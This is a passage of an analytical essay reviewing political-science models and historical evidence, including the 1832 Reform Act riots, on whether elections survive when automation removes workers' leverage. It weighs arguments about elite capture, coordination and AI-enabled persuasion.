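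von Knebel gives three different reasons why democracies have lasted. They have tended to grow faster, to win more of their wars, and to handle information better than dictatorships, whose central planners could not keep track of a whole economy. The review cites an estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues that income per person rises by about 20% after a country democratizes, but reports mixed evidence on whether democracies innovate more. AI could take away the information advantage first, by letting a dictatorship process far more data at the center. Automated weapons could do the same to the military advantage, since motivated citizen soldiers would matter less.

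On this account, democracies may gradually or suddenly give way to dictatorships, ending real elections. But a more efficient dictatorship elsewhere can end a democracy only if it conquers it or if the democracy's own citizens or elites decide to copy it. The review plausibly explains why elites might want to, citing rising inequality and a falling need for soldiers, but it gives less detail on how they would do so against opposition.

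### What created the vote and what keeps it

All of these writers use the history of how people won political rights to predict whether people will keep those rights. That inference needs separate support, because a condition that helped create an institution may not be necessary for its survival. In *Sweden's Transition to Democracy*, the political scientist Rustow (1971) distinguished the genetic question, "What brings a democracy into existence?", from the functional question, "What forces can sustain a democracy already in existence?"

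In Sweden, pressure won the vote, and agreement on democracy came later and protected it. Around 1900, the country's voting rules were among the most restrictive of any country with a representative constitution. After three decades of conflict, nearly all adult men and women had the vote by 1921. Few of the conservatives who finally agreed to this believed that democracy was the best or fairest form of government, but their successors came to accept it, and by the 1930s and 1940s conservatives took it for granted. Rustow concluded that democracy itself had produced much of this agreement.

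Wealth is a second example, and it seems to sustain democracy without creating it. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), which Przeworski wrote with three colleagues, followed 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. It found that richer dictatorships were no more likely than poorer ones to become democracies, but that affluence and falling inequality both helped existing democracies survive. If that is right, automation could help established democracies survive by making them richer, but endanger them by making them more unequal.

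The elite's position also changes once people can vote. Before the reforms, Sweden's ruling groups could keep their power by doing nothing. An elite that wants to end elections today has to agree on who will rule afterwards, find people to carry out the plan and accept the risk of failure, even if its reasons for granting the vote are gone.

This weakens the first argument most, since that argument reasons from the history of industrialization in reverse. It matters less for *The Intelligence Curse* and *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describe incentives that operate every year, both before and after the vote. Automation would also make a coup easier by removing the threat of strikes. But a writer who expects elections to end still has to show that the other deterrents, such as quarrels within the elite, frightened investors and officials who refuse to cooperate, would be too weak to prevent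 one.

The most useful evidence would come from established democracies where people lost leverage but kept the vote. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that countries that were already democratic when they discovered oil mostly avoided the decline in democracy seen elsewhere. Researchers could also look at groups of voters whom employers and armies stopped needing, and check whether governments began to ignore them or obstruct their voting. If neither happened, that would strengthen Boix's expectation that officeholders would repair the damage to win re-election. If both happened even in countries with strong courts and parties, that would strengthen the case that votes need a threat behind them.

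Even if elections can survive without popular leverage, people might be unable to restore them once lost. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* counted 40 transitions to dictatorship and 50 to democracy, so new democracies more than replaced the ones that failed. If full automation made such recoveries impossible and each democracy had a 0.2% chance of failing every year, about 18% would be gone after a century. At 1% a year, about 63% would. Some recoveries might still happen, since elites sometimes split and foreign powers sometimes intervene, but citizens would be much less able to bring one about themselves.

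## The case that elections can sustain themselves

Governments in rich countries regularly lose elections and leave office without strikes or riots forcing them out. People who think elections can sustain themselves explain this by the incentives that elections create. In a self-enforcing democracy, every party strong enough to overturn an election does better by accepting the result, whether or not it believes in democracy. Losers expect another chance to win, citizens use the vote to coordinate against a ruler who cheats, and officeholders who fear defeat repair harm that could turn people against the system.

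### Why losers wait for the next election

Przeworski modeled the first of these incentives as a coin toss. Two parties toss for office each term, and the winner takes more than half of what the government distributes. The loser could rebel and the winner could cancel the next toss, but both may do better by taking turns.

Suppose two parties divide 100 each term, with 70 going to the election's winner and 30 to the loser. If each wins half the time, each averages 50 a term. A loser who rebels has an even chance of ruling for good and taking everything, but the fighting permanently reduces the total to 80, so rebelling is worth an average of 40 a term. Accepting defeat brings 30 this term and an average of 50 in later terms, which is better if the loser values each term more than half as much as the one before.

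Real parties are rarely so evenly matched. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a working paper, restated the argument for unequal ones. In his version, a party accepts elections if

p ≥ (1 − d) × q

where p is its chance of winning an election, q is its chance of winning a fight, and d is the share of the country's income that the fight would destroy. If the rich would win 40% of elections and 80% of fights, they accept elections only when a fight would destroy at least half of all income.

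Automation could raise q by giving the rich machines that fight for them. If q reached 100%, the rich in this example would accept elections only if a fight destroyed at least 60% of income. Automation could also lower d by making strikes ineffective, since strikes are part of what makes a seizure of power destructive. The prospect of winning a later election helps keep the peace, but it isn't enough when one side is sure to win a fight and would lose little by starting one.

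*Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski 2005) explains why losers in rich countries are especially unlikely to fight. In its model, parties propose how to redistribute income, see the election result, and then either comply or try to set up a dictatorship. Democracy is fragile in poor countries but "impregnable" in developed ones, where turning against it puts too much at risk. Rich countries can also redistribute more income before provoking a revolt, and parties stay within that limit out of self-interest, even if no constitution sets it.

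The model assumes that dictatorship harms everyone, and Fearon describes this harm as physical insecurity. Suppose that losing an election costs the losers a fifth of their income. Each extra dollar matters less to people who have more, so on an invented scale this loss hurts by 25 points where people earn $10,000 and by only 6 where they earn $40,000. If insecurity under a dictator hurts by 10 points in both countries, losers who were sure they would win a fight for power would fight in the poor country and accept the election result in the rich one.

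Fearon objects that this explains democracy by assuming that people prefer it. But the assumption is reasonable, even for the very rich. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when the police arrested him in 2003, and he spent the next ten years in prison. An owner who helps to end elections has to trust whoever takes over, whether or not workers can strike.

Full automation might still raise the stakes so much that this fear could no longer sustain elections. In a footnote, Boix considers the possibility that AI could plan an economy as well as markets do. Control of the state would then determine who received almost everything, and the losing side in an election would lose far more.

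Elections might also survive as an arrangement within the elite. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) models a ruling elite whose members adopt elections to share power among themselves, even though citizens pose no threat of rebellion. Rival factions could therefore have reason to keep holding elections after full automation. Ordinary people would benefit if the factions had to compete for their support, but factions that did not otherwise need them could also agree to let fewer people vote.

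### How a vote helps people resist together

Citizens who outnumber a ruler can still lose, because each has to decide whether to resist without knowing what the others will do. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defense of rights as this kind of coordination problem. Suppose a ruler cancels an election, and city dwellers and farmers each decide whether to resist. A group that resists gives up 1. If both groups resist, the ruler backs down and each gains 3. If only one does, the resistance fails. The table gives the city dwellers' result first and the farmers' second.

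| | Farmers resist | Farmers give way |
|---|---|---|
| City resists | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| City gives way | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

It is stable for both groups to resist, because a group that dropped out would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. It is also stable for neither to resist, because a group that resisted alone would cut its payoff from 0 to −1. A group's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and it can expect to gain by resisting if it thinks the chance that the other will join is more than one in three.

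Two furious groups may therefore do nothing because neither knows whether the other has noticed. A public signal, which each group sees and knows the other has seen, can raise each group's estimate of the chance that the other will act to more than one in three. A cancelled election is a very clear signal because everybody knew the date.

The ruler can make this harder by wronging one group and bribing the other. If he pays the farmers 1 to stay quiet, they lose 2 in all by resisting and gain nothing immediately. Resisting is better for them only if they would lose more than 2 later by staying quiet, perhaps because the city would not help when the ruler turned on them. The groups in Weingast's model protect each other for this reason, and they don't have to like each other or agree about anything else.

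Fearon asked why anyone would hold elections if the threat of revolt already kept rulers honest. In his model, a ruler divides public money among many citizens, and each sees only their own share. The ruler can cheat people one at a time, and a protest by a few is too small for the rest to notice. Unless protests sometimes break out anyway, citizens end up with nothing. An election adds up these private grievances in a public count. Citizens then need only agree to rebel if the ruler skips the election or ignores the result.

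Elections also spare people unnecessary revolts. Suppose the government has 100 a year to spend, bad luck ruins one year in five whatever the ruler does, and a revolt costs citizens 20. By Fearon's formulas, if citizens value next year at nine tenths of this one, they get about 54 a year on average if they can punish a ruler only by revolting after every bad year, and about 58 if they can vote the ruler out and keep revolt in reserve.

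In this model, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's, the vote relies on a threat of revolt. Here, though, people don't have to wait for a crisis to use that threat, because each election gives them an occasion. They must also have something to defend. Under the same assumptions, if protesting is as bad for each citizen as losing 90, citizens will protest only if they are getting at least 10 a year from the government. A democracy that left most people with almost nothing after automation would have few defenders, even if it held every election on time.

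Written rules can coordinate people in the same way. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, the published version of his paper, Fearon (2011) stresses known rules alongside the calendar. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting constitution shows citizens when officials have overstepped and lowers the stakes of politics for ordinary people and powerful elites. But Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of only sixteen years.

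Rulers can avoid sending a clear signal by cheating gradually. They may ban one candidate, buy a television station or pad the count in a few districts, and no single step makes it clear to everyone that it is time to protest. Fearon calls this the potential Achilles' heel of his solution and gives Vladimir Putin's Russia as an example. Election monitors can help. He cites a study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which the incumbent did almost 6% worse on average at polling stations with observers, and notes that monitors' reports prompted the protests that overturned a fraudulent result in Ukraine the following year.

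The timing of democratic transitions somewhat supports the idea that expectations matter. Between 1989 and 1992, the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half, in 31 transitions, 18 of them outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Incomes and cultures cannot have changed that fast in so many places, so Fearon thinks people were learning from events abroad. Many dictators also lost their foreign backers when the Cold War ended, which could explain part of the increase.

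Experimental evidence gives the game less support. *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* reports a field experiment on Hong Kong's democracy movement. Students became less likely to join a march when they learned that more people planned to go than they had expected, perhaps because they felt the march could do without them. An annual march matters less than a stolen election, and people may behave differently when the outcome depends on them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a public signal always brings people out.

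### What resisting means if strikes do nothing

The game assumes that joint resistance works but doesn't specify how. If strikes do nothing, people need another way to make the ruler back down, and it may succeed only some of the time. Suppose two groups acting together win half the time. Each must then be two-thirds sure that the other will join before resisting is worthwhile, up from one-third. If they win less than one time in three, resisting is never worthwhile, and no signal can persuade them to do it.

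Some parts of the mechanism would survive the end of strikes, and others would fail only if machines also carried out the ruler's orders.

| What has to happen | What it depends on | If strikes do nothing | If machines also enforce orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn together that the ruler cheated | A known date, an honest count, free news | Still works | Still works unless the ruler controls the news |
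| Each group expects others to resist | Shared expectations | Weaker where past resistance relied on strikes | Weaker still |
| The ruler and his allies lose income | Labor | Fails | Fails |
| Crowds are too large to disperse | Numbers, and police who hesitate | Still works | Mostly fails |
| Orders go unexecuted | Officials' obedience | Still works | Mostly fails |
| Powerful allies change sides | Shared expectations within the elite | Still works | Depends on who controls the machines |

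Officials matter most in the middle stage, when factories have automated but the state has not. Tax inspectors who stop collecting and police officers who stay home are using a form of labor leverage, because they too are withdrawing their work. Only a small part of the workforce has this leverage, but it would last as long as governments kept human staff, even after dockers and train drivers had lost theirs. Ministries that replaced clerks with software to save money would remove it, even if no one intended that.

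Protesters also depend on the police hesitating to act against them. Fearon observes that protest usually gets safer as more people join, and adds that joining the crowds in Ukraine may even have been fun. A large crowd is safer partly because officers cannot arrest everyone and may not want to hurt their neighbors. Boix expects that governments may at some point have a completely robotized police force, which would have neither limitation.

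Ordinary people can also punish a ruler's helpers without stopping production. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that law often works because people punish the same offenses by refusing to cooperate or by damaging the offender's reputation. Clear, stable and public rules let them know which offenses to punish. A professional body might expel a judge who certified a false count, and neighbors might shun him. But many of these penalties work because the punisher has something the offender wants, so a refusal to do business would hurt less in an economy where people had nothing to sell. Friends and relatives could still make a judge's life miserable.

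A leader's own supporters may be the most durable check. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) argues that a leader is tempted to break his promises once his supporters have put him in power, so few people will back a leader whom nobody can judge. A leader can recruit more supporters by organizing them into a court with the power to bring him down. This check depends on leaders needing supporters, not on workers being able to strike. Machines would reduce the number of supporters a leader needed, but he would still depend on engineers, commanders and the owners of AI companies unless he could run all the machines alone.

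A court of supporters protects its own members and may do little for the public. In a similar outcome of Fearon's model, the few people whose protest could topple the ruler share the benefits and everyone else gets nothing. The early United States shows that a constitutional order can last for decades on such terms. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that, apart from slavery, its constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800. Enslaved people had no vote for decades after that, and disputes over slavery caused the crises that threatened the system.

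### Officeholders who repair the damage

Of these mechanisms, Boix's re-equilibration depends least on resistance. A government that expected to lose office over automation might pay for retraining or block some uses of the technology. This requires an honest vote and politicians who want to win it. Boix adds that the shock from automation must not be too sudden or too large.

Boix's best evidence comes from a period when business needed workers. After the Second World War, public spending on health and education helped voters get better jobs and gave employers a healthier, better-trained workforce, so both had reason to support it. Boix thinks AI firms that hired only a fraction of the labor force might resist such spending, and voters without good jobs might demand straightforward redistribution. Governments would then have to act for voters against the richest firms, whose owners could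 use campaign contributions to oppose redistribution. In the United States, the top 0.01% of households already gave 40% of federal campaign contributions in 2012.

Free Systems' essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) estimates how strongly American voters would react. In recent elections, each extra percentage point of unemployment has gone with a loss of about one point of the vote for the president's party. Its guess is that a real backlash would start once unemployment rose two points and people blamed AI. Two points of the vote would have been enough to change the 2024 result. The estimate comes from ordinary recessions, in which output and jobs fall together, so it may not hold if jobs disappeared during a boom.

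In May 2026, AI was not among the twenty issues Americans considered most important, and politicians had proposed little to deal with mass job losses. This is only weak evidence against Boix, because few people had lost their jobs to AI by then. But governments that wait for voters to complain will respond late, and his mechanism works worst when jobs disappear quickly.

Free Systems also doubts that elections alone have produced such bargains. It attributes Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal to pressure from Senator Huey Long, the Townsend movement and sit-down strikes, in which workers occupied their factories. The most famous of those strikes, at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, began in December 1936, more than a year after Congress had created Social Security. Other large strikes took place in 1934, so labor cannot be left out of the explanation. But Long was a politician preparing to challenge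 Roosevelt for votes, and the Townsend movement campaigned for pensions on behalf of old people, who could not shut down a factory. The New Deal is better evidence that organized voters and strikers were effective together than that either would have succeeded alone.

### Rich democracies since 2007

If elections sustain themselves mainly through these incentives, democracies should last longest where losing an election is easiest to bear. Of the 69 democratic breakdowns that Boix counts up to 2007, half occurred in countries with incomes below $2,500 a head in 1996 dollars, a third between $2,500 and $5,000, about a sixth between $5,000 and $10,000, and none above $10,000.

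High incomes may have protected democracies only because they came with low inequality, which AI might reverse. Boix gives two reasons to think rich democracies can survive high inequality. First, rich countries have nearly eliminated the poverty that used to drive riots and coups. Second, his research with two colleagues found that high levels of development cancel the harm inequality does to democratic stability, apparently because higher taxes hardly hurt people who are already very rich. The second reason is weaker if the rich want control over the state as much as they want income.

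A record without failures also doesn't prove that failure is impossible. Suppose 30 democracies had been above the line for 50 years, which is 1,500 country-years. If each had a 0.2% chance of collapsing in any year, there would still be a 5% chance that none would collapse.

Hungary is the hardest case for Boix since his data ended. The Fidesz party won power in 2010, replaced the constitution and rewrote the election law in its own favor. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems every year, concluded that Hungary was no longer a democracy. Hungary was above the line of $10,000 in 1996 dollars, roughly $20,000 in today's money. V-Dem came to rate Turkey as an autocracy too, and Thailand's army overthrew an elected government in 2014, but whether those two countries were above the line depends on how economists compare prices.

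Hungary refutes Boix's claim if democracy requires fair elections, as his definition does, but not the narrower claim that no army or party has openly abolished elections in a clearly rich democracy. Fidesz kept holding elections that opponents could contest, and they won the mayoralty of Budapest in 2019. The Hungarian case fits Fearon's warning about gradual cheating better than it fits a theory in which losers fight. It also offers little support for the view that labor leverage protects elections, because Hungary's factories needed their workers throughout.

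### Boix on full automation and on poorer countries

Boix thinks a full democratic crisis is unlikely in rich countries. Under full automation, he expects average incomes there to rise and wealth to become easier to move abroad, and he thinks both changes favor democracy. He also expects extremely unequal incomes if machines stay expensive, since their owners would receive all the returns from production. If AI made machines cheap, many people could own a small automated workshop, and incomes would be less unequal. He does not separately assess the balance of these forces under full automation, so his optimism is better supported for a world in which skilled people still work.

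He suggests giving everyone a stake in the machines through a sum of capital at birth, perhaps paid for by a tax on robots. People could spend only the returns. Owners of capital have more to lose from a ruler who confiscates property, so the policy might also give people more reason to resist such a ruler. But a government could later take the capital away, so the grant would be safest if made while voters still had other kinds of power.

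Poorer countries have worse prospects. Many of them grew by offering cheap labor to foreign manufacturers. Companies that can run factories without workers would lose that reason to locate there and could move production back near their richest customers. Middle-income countries might then stop growing or even shrink, and the poorest might never industrialize. Their governments would face angry voters and have less money for retraining or benefits, so Boix expects existing democracies to become more fragile and dictatorships less likely to democratize.

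Researchers disagree about how much income affects whether a dictatorship becomes a democracy. *Endogenous Democratization* (Boix and Stokes 2003) challenged the finding that richer dictatorships are no more likely than poor ones to do so. If the paper is right, dictatorships whose economies stopped growing would lose one of the routes to democracy. As a remedy, Boix proposes opening borders gradually so that people can move to where the machines are, though he expects voters in rich countries to object.

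## The case that elections continue while elites take the decisions

Elections could survive for the reasons Przeworski, Weingast and Boix give and still decide very little. Scholars who expect this outcome think elites would leave people's formal power intact but outweigh it with their own actual power, keeping taxes and regulations close to what the richest people want.

### Why winning the vote may change little

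In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) changed their earlier theory to let the elite buy actual power. Each year the elite and the citizens compete, and the stronger side chooses the economic rules and next year's political system. Citizens draw strength from the vote and from their numbers, which help them more in some years than in others. The elite gains strength by spending on lobbying, parties, bribes or private force.

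Citizens could spend too, but in the model they don't, because each has too little at stake. In the earlier example, ten rich people receive 60 of a total income of 100, and the vote moves 25 a year from them to ninety poor people. Each rich person loses 2.5 and might pay a lobbyist to keep it, but each poor person gains less than 0.3, and hardly anyone would pay a lobbyist for that.

Suppose the poor want a yearly tax that would take 25 from the rich, and the rich act together to stop it. Every 4 the rich spend halves the chance of the tax. The first 4 saves them 12.5 on average, the second 6.25 and the third only about 3, so they stop at 8 and avoid the tax three years in four. If the poor then gain the right to vote, and the rich must spend 5 more to cancel the advantage this brings, the rich spend 13 and still avoid the tax three years in four, so the poor are no richer than before. Acemoglu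 and Robinson call this result invariance.

The main historical example is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained their freedom and the vote, but planters kept their estates and used violence and limits on workers' movement to keep wages low. The planters also took the vote away, so the South is a clearer example of actual power defeating formal power than of elections continuing under elite control.

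Strong enough democratic institutions can deter the elite from spending to overcome the vote. If cancelling the vote's advantage costs 15, the rich in the example would have to spend 23 to save an average of less than 19, so they spend nothing and pay the tax. The table shows how this changes as their share of income rises. The last row assumes full automation and the 90% tax that voters might then choose.

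| Income of the rich, out of 100 | Yearly cost of the tax to them | Spending if votes are weak (5 to cancel) | Spending if votes are strong (15 to cancel) | Chance of avoiding the tax if they spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 13 | 0 | 75% |
| 90 | 40 | 17 | 27 | 88% |
| 100 | 81 | 21 | 31 | 94% |

Limits on campaign money, like other institutions that protect voters when the rich receive 60, fail when the rich receive 90. Suppose such limits doubled the cost of each halving to 8. With weak votes, the rich would have to spend 13 to save 12.5 when they receive 60, so they would stop spending. Under full automation, they would spend 29 and still avoid the tax seven years in eight.

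Acemoglu and Robinson mainly had in mind landowners who controlled politics to keep labor cheap. Full automation would remove that motive, but they note that the same reasoning applies to an elite resisting redistribution. They also found that, at least under their simplest assumptions, a smaller elite spends more per member and wins more often. This matters if a few companies come to own most of the machines.

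They call one version of the model captured democracy. In it, abolishing elections is harder than influencing policy. The elite gets its preferred economic rules more often under democracy than under its own rule, because money spent on influence also gives it a chance of ending democracy. Citizens keep choosing democracy for the public services it brings them. The result about economic rules depends on a particular assumption about how citizens' strength varies from year to year. The more modest claim, that elites spend more to offset some of the vote's effect, holds under weaker assumptions.

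### How elites get their way

Elites can narrow the choices that parties offer voters. In *Post-Democracy* (2004), the British sociologist Colin Crouch described countries where elections still change governments, but rival teams of professional persuaders limit debate to a few issues they have chosen, and ministers settle policy in private with business. He blamed this partly on the shrinking industrial working class. In *Ruling the Void* (2013), the Irish political scientist Peter Mair described citizens withdrawing from parties while politicians withdrew into state institutions. Both wrote about countries where workers could still strike, so automation did not start post-democracy, though it might speed it up.

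Campaigns need money, and the owner of a newspaper or social network can influence which proposals people hear about. Governments can also hand decisions to central banks, courts or international bodies, as Mair thought European governments had done through the European Union. Delegation is harder to judge than the other routes, because independent courts and election commissions also restrain elites. Much depends on who appoints their members and whether an elected majority can change their powers.

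The threat to move capital abroad may keep taxes low without any capital leaving, if the government believes it. AI companies might be able to make a stronger threat. Carvalho (2025) suggests in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that they could launch the equivalent of national strikes against countries by denying them access to critical software. Owners would then have the kind of leverage that workers had lost. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk. This part of it depends on a few companies staying well ahead, because a government that could switch to a rival within days would have little to fear.

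Departing rulers can write protection for themselves into a new democracy's constitution. According to Albertus and Menaldo (2018) in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, such rulers have used tools such as favorable electoral systems, appointed legislators, legal immunity and large majorities required for constitutional amendments. In an article on the same research, *How flawed constitutions undermine democracy*, they report that in 80 of the 122 transitions to democracy since 1800, the new democracy inherited its constitution from authoritarian rulers.

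South Africa's outgoing apartheid government obtained five years of shared power from 1994, a veto for whites over some local policies, and job protection for soldiers, police and civil servants, most of them white. Two decades later, inequality was higher than at the end of apartheid. The constitutional deal can explain only part of this, since the power-sharing was temporary, and Albertus and Menaldo themselves describe a new black elite that wanted to protect its own wealth.

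Albertus and Menaldo (2013) found, across many countries, that between 1972 and 2008 democracy went with more redistribution only where the old elite was weak at the transition, for example because it faced revolutionary pressure. Redistribution was greater where the new democracy replaced the old elite's constitution. Countries that can do this probably have weaker elites to begin with, so the constitution's own effect is hard to isolate, although the study used statistical methods designed for that problem. The finding gives some support to the view that what votes achieve depends on a threat, because the pressure people could exert when they won the vote affected what they got from it.

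### What cheaper persuasion would change

An elite that needs a majority can also try to change what the majority wants. In the model in *Polarization by Design*, a ruling elite can adopt a policy only if at least half the public supports it. Each year, circumstances determine which of two policies the elite prefers, and the elite can pay to shift public opinion. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

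Suppose an elite needs majority support for its policy, and that shifting 5% of the public costs 1 unit while shifting 10% costs 4. This year 60% support the policy the elite wants, but there is an even chance that it will want the opposite policy next year. If it does nothing now, it will spend an average of 2 units next year. If it spends 1 unit now to reduce support to 55%, it will spend an average of 0.5 next year, for a total of 1.5. The elite therefore weakens support for a policy it currently favors. An evenly split public suits it best, because a tiny push can then produce a majority for either policy. As persuasion gets cheaper, the elite moves the public towards an even split faster.

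Competition between elites can reverse this. If two elites take turns in office and always want opposite policies, an evenly split public is dangerous for the one in office, because its rival can tip the balance just as easily. If getting its way is worth 16 to each elite, the rival will not try to shift more than 20% of the public, so a majority of 70% is safe. The elite in office may therefore build a broad consensus and leave it in place.

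That protection depends on persuasion being expensive. If AI cut the price of persuasion to a quarter, only majorities of 90% would be safe. At a tenth, a rival could profitably overturn even unanimous public opinion. In simulations with low costs, both elites went back to dividing the public because neither could build a lasting majority.

The model is purely theoretical and assumes that only the elite in office can persuade people, that its spending always works, and that no journalists or opposition parties answer it. If AI also made it cheaper to answer propaganda, that would offset some of the effect. Polarization here means only an even split on one question, so people on opposite sides need not dislike each other. The ruling elite might also want what is good for the public.

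Cheap persuasion would also weaken the strong institutions in the table. If every 2 spent halved the poor's chance of getting their tax, the rich who receive 60 could spend 21 to save an average of nearly 22, even if cancelling the vote's advantage still cost 15. They would find it just worthwhile to fight a tax they had previously accepted.

### Whether owners would share the gains

Owners need customers, so they might choose to share the gains from automation even if voters could not force them to. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, examined this possibility in a model where AI replaces all skilled workers. Everyone then earns the same low wage, and people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities. Makers of necessities still sell to everyone, but makers of more sophisticated goods lose their market.

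Suppose each person earns €10 a day and every good sells for €1 and costs €0.50 to make. People can afford only the first ten goods, which are necessities, so the owner who makes the fifteenth sells nothing unless incomes rise to €15. A tax of two thirds on profits, paid out as a basic income, would achieve that. The owner of the fifteenth good would then earn about €0.17 per customer after tax instead of nothing, while the profit of each of the ten makers of necessities would fall from €0.50 to €0.17.

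If the maker of the fifteenth good could decide alone, the country would get AI and a basic income. If the state could not collect enough tax to fund that income, this owner would block AI to preserve the jobs of skilled customers. When owners instead compete by paying politicians, the makers of necessities win because they can pay more to stop the tax. The tax costs them a total of €3.33 per customer in the example, while the makers of the next five goods gain only €0.83. Redistribution falls to zero because each euro given away returns to the owners as only €0.50 of profit.

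Saint-Paul found two exceptions. If popular pressure made heavy redistribution unavoidable, the makers of necessities would rather block AI than pay for the redistribution. Owners might also block AI together if they valued staying in business for its own sake, since many of their firms would otherwise disappear.

These results do not show that voters would lose, because Saint-Paul assumes that oligarchs hold political power. He calls this a reasonable picture of modern societies but does not test it. People in his model also still earn some wages. If they earned nothing, firms could sell them nothing and would have no profits to tax, so the model cannot describe full automation, when owners might produce mainly for one another.

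### Rival elites and attentive voters

Rivalry among owners could help voters. Makers of sophisticated goods want the public to have money to spend, so they could support a party that promised a basic income. Saint-Paul notes that giving workers more influence would have much the same effect as letting a maker of such goods decide. Newspapers and parties also gain from exposing a rival's deals, and a minister caught selling a tax break may lose the next election.

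Voters can punish only what they notice, so elites should find it easiest to capture policy on technical matters, such as the rules for writing off investments. Under full automation, almost everyone's income would depend on how the state divided the output of the machines, and an elite would find it hard to hide that decision in technical rules. This is the best reason to think elections would still restrain owners. However, owners who otherwise compete may still agree on low taxes, and a new party would need money and publicity to break that agreement.

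Hard-fought elections are weak evidence that voters are in control. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* observes that most of the world's democracies exclude large parts of the population from representation and place few constraints on the executive, yet nearly all hold contested, often bitter elections.

Low taxes on the rich are also weak evidence of capture, since many voters oppose high taxes on principle or fear that they destroy jobs. Researchers can learn more from issues on which the rich and the majority disagree, and several have measured whose views policy follows on those issues. They could also study what happens when influence becomes harder to buy, for example after a country bans large donations. If policy moves towards what most people already wanted, money had been holding it back. If policy stays the same, voters may have agreed with it all along, or donors may have found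 another way to influence it.

Neither test works if the elite has shaped public opinion, because policy and opinion will then match. Researchers would have to check whether opinions shifted after a television station or social network changed owners, and whether people kept their new views once they had heard the other side.

The threat to move capital is even harder to detect. People may sincerely vote for low taxes because they expect owners to leave if taxes rise. If many countries agreed on a common minimum tax, leaving would be less attractive. If voters then began to demand higher taxes, their earlier restraint would have come more from the threat than from their own wishes.

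## Why elites extended the vote: revolt, strikes and party competition

European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century amid riots, strikes and competition between parties for seats. A minister who proposed reform might have feared revolution, wanted new supporters, or both. Economists have tried to separate these motives by comparing places and years in which elites had more reason to fear revolution with those in which they had less.

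### Riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Before 1832, at most 3% of the English could vote. Landowners chose the members of Parliament (MPs) for many small boroughs, while Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no MPs at all. The Great Reform Act moved seats from the smallest boroughs to the industrial cities and the counties, and gave the vote to town householders with property worth at least £10 a year. It roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population.

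In August 1830, farm laborers began to riot in the Kent village of Sevenoaks. Over the next few months, laborers across southern and eastern England smashed threshing machines, burned haystacks and extorted money from farmers and parsons, often after sending letters signed by an imaginary Captain Swing. They were poor, and the bad harvest of 1828–1829 and the machines had made their position worse. They had no union, and historians have found little evidence that they wanted to reform Parliament. Troops eventually put down the riots.

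Most of the Swing riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on the reform bill, which the Whigs and Radicals supported and nearly all Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies and tested whether voters with more riots nearby moved further towards reform.

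Because riots might have been most common in places that were turning against the Tories for other reasons, Aidt and Franck used the way the riots spread to estimate their effect. Laborers imitated riots that they saw or heard about from travelers, so the unrest spread outwards along the main roads. A constituency's distance from Sevenoaks therefore helps to predict how many riots it had, and no politician could have chosen that distance to suit the election. Using a road map from the early 1830s, Aidt and Franck found that each extra day's walk from Sevenoaks went with about one fewer riot and a 2.6 percentage point smaller share of seats for reformers. Dividing the second number by the first gives an effect of about 2.5 points per riot.

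The reformers' average share of seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the elections, and the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby.

| Method | Estimated effect | Average gain for reformers | Share of the actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare constituencies with more and fewer riots, allowing for past voting and local conditions | 0.47 points per riot | 4.5 points | About a third |
| Match constituencies that had at least two riots with similar ones that had one or none | 14 points | 10 points | About three quarters |
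| Use only the differences that come from distance to Sevenoaks | 2.5 points per riot | 24 points | More than all of it |

Aidt and Franck say the first method's estimate accounts for about half of the rise, but 9.5 riots at 0.47 points each come to only a third. The last estimate looks too large because, taken literally, it means reformers would have won about a third of the seats without the riots, fewer than in 1830. Distance from Sevenoaks is also hard to tell apart from distance to the south-east corner of England. When Aidt and Franck added each constituency's latitude and longitude, distance from Sevenoaks hardly predicted the riots, although a test designed for this problem still found an effect.

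The evidence that the riots had some effect is stronger than the evidence for how large it was. Where the riots happened did not predict how constituencies voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835. Riots between 50 and 75 km away made no clear difference in 1831, so voters seem to have reacted to violence they saw for themselves.

The rioters gained no votes from the Act. Aidt and Franck think voters feared an alliance between the laborers and radical politicians, and backed a limited reform to satisfy the middle-class people who might have led a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson's model could not represent a concession to the possible leaders alone, because it treated the poor as a single group. If Aidt and Franck are right, the Act is a discouraging precedent for people who lose their work to machines, since their anger could frighten an elite into making concessions to somebody else.

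The 1832 reform bill could have failed at five points, and Aidt and Franck measured the effect of the fear of revolution at only one of them. The Whig leaders had wanted limited reform long before the riots, partly because they expected property owners in the towns to support them. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the bill by 302 votes to 301. The House of Lords rejected it later that year. The Lords gave way only in 1832, after riots in the Midlands and the north, when the king promised to create enough new lords to pass it. Aidt and Franck think Parliament would have reformed itself without the threat of revolution, but later than 1832.

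### Revolutions abroad and the vote in Europe

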